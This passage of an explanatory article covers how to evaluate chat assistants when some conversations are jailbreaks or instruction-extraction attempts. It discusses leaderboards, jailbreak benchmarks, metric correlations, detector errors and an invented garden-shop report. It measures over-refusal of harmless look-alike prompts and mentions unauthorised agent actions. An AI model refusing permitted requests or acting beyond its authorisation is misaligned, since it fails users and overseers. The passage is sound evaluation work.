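Giving both systems the same attack share in the calculation fixes part of this problem. The kinds of attack also have to be similar, because a system that mostly faced insults had an easier task than one that mostly faced requests for poison. A system that refuses more may also raise its own share of attack turns, since users in Kireyev's data tried jailbreak tactics more often after a refusal than after an answer. Counting conversations that contain an attack, rather than attack turns, reduces this effect.

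**Reporting scores separately** for attacks and ordinary conversations shows which system is better at each, and lets readers weight the scores by the share of attacks they expect. This is the best default for comparing systems. It can still mislead if the attack group is very small, or if readers look only at the gap between the groups, since a system with equally poor scores on both has no gap.

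### What leaderboards and benchmarks do

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) removes some prompts and pools the rest. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena uses a language model to identify conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, then discards them. These conversations account for less than 4% of votes. The filter keeps the voting blind, and Arena's *FAQ* states that the site counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous.

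Arena also limits how many times the most common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes and probably thins out copied jailbreak templates. Another filter drops users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. None of these filters targets jailbreaks or abuse, and the site's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, has no rule for either. An attacker's vote against a good refusal can therefore lower a model's rank, and Pasch found that refusals lose many votes.

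Arena mostly chooses models at random, so models tested in the same period should face similar attack shares. The mismatch between A and B is therefore unlikely there, but the ranking still depends on how common attacks are. Arena calculates it with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single strength *β* and estimates the chance that A beats B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*ₐ − *β*ᵦ)).

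When a ranking gives each system a single strength, a system that is slightly better on common prompts can outrank one that is much better on rare prompts. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that, on another leaderboard, versions of Claude that reasoned at length before answering beat the standard versions on difficult prompts, but such prompts were too rare to give them an overall advantage. Attacks are also rare, so a pooled ranking could hide a large difference in how systems handle them. Fitting the ranking model separately to attack and ordinary prompts would reveal that difference.

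Scale AI lets voters choose "both good" or "both bad", but its ranking formula counts either vote as a tie. An evaluator who collects the two votes separately should also report them separately, especially for attacks.

Safety benchmarks usually report attack results separately from quality scores. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. The share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap. For violent crimes, the share rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, so the models' replies to plain requests gave almost no indication of how they would respond to attacks.

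Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or simply failed to understand them, or the AI judge may have misread the replies. The gap between the two rates isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores. MLCommons, the organisation behind the benchmark, introduced the gap as a measure in an earlier version, when all 39 models did worse under attack.

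Other organisations use measures that cannot sensibly be averaged with quality scores. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by how much it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. Among the four models tested, the highest cost was more than a hundred times the lowest. Arena added a separate Alignment Index in October 2026, but it measures failures such as unauthorised actions by AI agents, not resistance to hostile users.

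### Attacks can flatter a metric

Pooling also affects tests of automatic metrics. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, tested 23 metrics in the usual way, by correlating their scores with human scores. One common measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (*s*ₓ*s*ᵧ).

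The covariance, cov(*x*, *y*), is the average of (*x* − mean of *x*) × (*y* − mean of *y*) over all replies, and *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the standard deviations of *x* and *y*.

Suppose 10% of replies respond to attacks, and both people and the metric score those replies two points lower on average. Within each group, both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.7 and are uncorrelated. The difference between the groups creates a covariance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 × 2 = 0.36. It also adds 0.36 to the variance of each set of scores, which becomes 0.7² + 0.36 = 0.85. The pooled correlation is 0.36 / 0.85 = 0.42. The metric can only distinguish attacks from ordinary messages, but this correlation makes it look moderately good at judging replies.

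Spearman correlation has the same problem because it is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Replies to attacks fill most of the bottom places in both rankings, which makes the rankings look similar. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, the pooled Spearman correlation is about 0.25, which is higher than 0.17, the best average in the 2025 competition that Mendonça and colleagues ran.

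Pooling can also make a useful metric look useless. Suppose another metric correlates at 0.5 with human ratings within each group, but scores replies to attacks two points higher than other replies because it gives echoes high scores. Its pooled correlation is (0.5 × 0.49 − 0.36) / 0.85 = −0.14.

The solution is to divide the data by attack label and calculate the correlation within each group. Yeh and colleagues did the same with dialogue length and type of system.

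### Uncertainty from a small number of attacks

System A's average of 2.0 on attacks comes from only 40 conversations. If their scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% interval is

±1.96 × 1.2 / √40 = ±0.37,

or about 1.6 to 2.4. B's interval is ±0.19 because it has four times as many attacks. B is clearly better on attacks, since its lead of 1.4 points has an interval of about 1.0 to 1.8. The attack share at which the ranking changes is much less certain. If ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, it could be anywhere from about 7% to 18%.

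Even these intervals are too narrow if a few people wrote most of the attacks. Suppose ten users each had four of the 40 conversations, and scores for the same user's conversations have a correlation of 0.5. The 40 conversations then provide about as much information as 40 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 16 independent ones, and the interval widens to ±0.59. An evaluator can account for this with a bootstrap that draws users at random with replacement, keeping each user's conversations together, and recalculates the average. The middle 95% of the averages from a few thousand repeats gives the interval. With only ten users, this interval would also be rough.

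Repeated runs of one prompt cause the same problem. Weidener and colleagues sent each of their 15 openly harmful requests five times, and seven models each refused all 75 times. The published interval for these models' refusal rate is 95.1% to 100%, calculated as if the 75 replies were independent. If the five runs of a prompt always give the same result, there are only 15 independent observations, and the lower end falls to about 80%.

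Maple and colleagues had only 24 plain requests for each type of harm, which they rewrote many times. They did not publish each model's results by type of harm because they couldn't give a margin of error that included the judge's mistakes. The garden shop should be just as careful with small categories. If three customers tried to extract the assistant's instructions and one succeeded, it should report "1 of 3" rather than "33%", so that readers can see how few attempts there were.

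### Detection errors mix the groups

In the example so far, every attack label is correct. Suppose the shop instead uses a detector that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary conversations. It would flag 36 attacks and 38 ordinary conversations for system A, and 144 attacks and 32 ordinary conversations for system B.

| Average score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 2.00 | 3.40 |
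| Flagged conversations | 3.23 | 3.55 |
| Real ordinary conversations | 4.40 | 4.20 |
| Unflagged conversations | 4.39 | 4.18 |

The averages for ordinary conversations hardly change, but B's lead on attacks shrinks from 1.40 points to 0.31. More than half of A's flagged conversations are ordinary ones whose high scores mask its failures on attacks. The detector has the same error rates for both systems, but it distorts A's score far more because A faced fewer attacks.

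If the evaluator knows what share *π* of the flagged conversations are real attacks, a simple correction is

attack average = (*F* − (1 − *π*)*O*) / *π*,

where *F* is the average for flagged conversations and *O* is the average for ordinary ones. For A, *π* is 36/74, and using the unflagged average for *O* gives about 2.0. The correction assumes that wrongly flagged conversations score like other ordinary ones. Many of them are look-alikes, which the system may over-refuse, so this assumption is doubtful. In this example, it would be better to have people read all 250 flagged conversations.

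Errors in labelling the replies also affect the scores. In a calibration set, Maple and colleagues' judge wrongly marked 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. At that rate, it would have marked about 37.9% of the benchmark's replies as unsafe even if all of them had been safe. It marked only 11.08% and 18.65%, so its false-alarm rate on the benchmark must have been much lower. The calibration replies were probably harder to judge because they all came from jailbreaks. An evaluator should therefore measure a judge's errors separately for attacks and ordinary conversations.

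### Later turns and whole dialogues

An attack can affect scores after the user has stopped attacking. Suppose the customer asks for a poison dose in the third turn, gets a refusal, and then asks about tomatoes. If the assistant responds with another warning about dogs, it has answered an ordinary question poorly. If it instead gave the dose in the third turn, a rater may still be annoyed and mark down a good answer about tomatoes.

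An attack can also affect the replies that come after it, so more replies can be affected than the share of attack turns suggests. If 20% of dialogues have one attack, always in the third of ten user turns, then 2% of all user turns contain an attack and 14% follow one. If replies after an attack score half a point lower, the average for all non-attack turns falls by about 0.07, which is a third of A's lead over B on ordinary conversations.

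A separate label for turns that follow an attack helps the evaluator see how the attack affects later replies. Replies may get worse in long conversations anyway, so the evaluator can compare these turns with turns at the same position in dialogues without an attack. Raters should still see the attack, because without it an assistant that later says "as I mentioned, I can't help with that" will seem incoherent.

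Leaderboard operators have found that earlier turns affect votes. In 2026, Arena began turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons between two models partway through. Models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier replies, so Arena added a correction to its ranking. Scale AI also adjusts for whether a model was already part of the conversation. Neither adjustment accounts for earlier attacks, though a model may be at a disadvantage if it takes over after an attack on another model has succeeded.

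A dialogue-level score can't be divided into an attack part and an ordinary part. If nine replies score 4.6 and the one with the poison dose scores 1, the average is 4.24, but a rater judging whether the assistant was acceptable at all could reasonably give the whole dialogue a 1. Evaluators should report dialogue-level scores separately for dialogues with and without an attack.

Single-message tests are a poor substitute for tests of whole conversations. Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared the two in *Proprietary Problems* (2026). The share of successful attacks differed by as much as 55 percentage points for one model, and which kind of test had the higher share varied between models.

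### A sample report

A complete report also needs harmless prompts that look like attacks, because attack data can't show how often a system refuses harmless requests. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, makes this point about its own refusal figures, which come only from risky and adversarial questions. The harmless prompts also need to be paired with attacks. *aiXamine* (2025) scores most of its over-refusal tests by the share of prompts a system answers, so a system that never refuses gets full marks on those tests. For XSTest, it also checks whether the system refuses the unsafe prompts.

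The garden shop might report its results as follows, though all of them are invented. People labelled all 1,600 conversations, and the shop also sent both systems the same 100 look-alikes. The ranges are 95% intervals and assume that each conversation came from a different user.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an attack | 40 of 800: 5% (3.7–6.7%) | 160 of 800: 20% (17.4–22.9%) |
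| Attacks seeking forbidden content | 24 of 40 (60%) | 90 of 160 (56%) |
| Quality, ordinary conversations (1–5) | 4.40 ± 0.06 | 4.20 ± 0.06 |
| Quality, conversations with an attack (1–5) | 2.00 ± 0.37 | 3.40 ± 0.19 |
| System went off track after an attack | 22 of 40: 55% (40–69%) | 24 of 160: 15% (10–21%) |
| Safety: system revealed something it should have withheld | 14 of 40: 35% (22–50%) | 12 of 160: 8% (4–13%) |
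| Over-refusals on look-alikes | 6 of 100: 6% (3–12%) | 18 of 100: 18% (12–27%) |
| Average quality with the attacks received | 4.28 | 4.04 |
| Average quality if 20% of conversations had an attack | 3.92 ± 0.09 | 4.04 ± 0.06 |

| Check on the labels and scores | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that the automatic detector caught | 180 of 200: 90% (85–93%) |
| Ordinary conversations that it wrongly flagged | 70 of 1,400: 5% (4–6%) |
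| Agreement on which conversations contained an attack | Kappa 0.74 |
| Agreement on whether the system went off track | Kappa 0.81 |
| Agreement between raters on quality | Alpha 0.62 for ordinary conversations, 0.45 for attacks |
| AI judge's Spearman correlation with people | 0.48 for ordinary conversations, 0.15 for attacks |

The judge's low correlation on attacks means the shop should keep using people to score those conversations. If the shop expects attacks in 2% of conversations, A would have the higher average, 4.35 to 4.18, but it would also reveal something it should have withheld about seven times in every 1,000 conversations, compared with once or twice for B. If that information could include a dose that kills a dog, the shop may prefer B despite its lower average and work on reducing its over-refusals.
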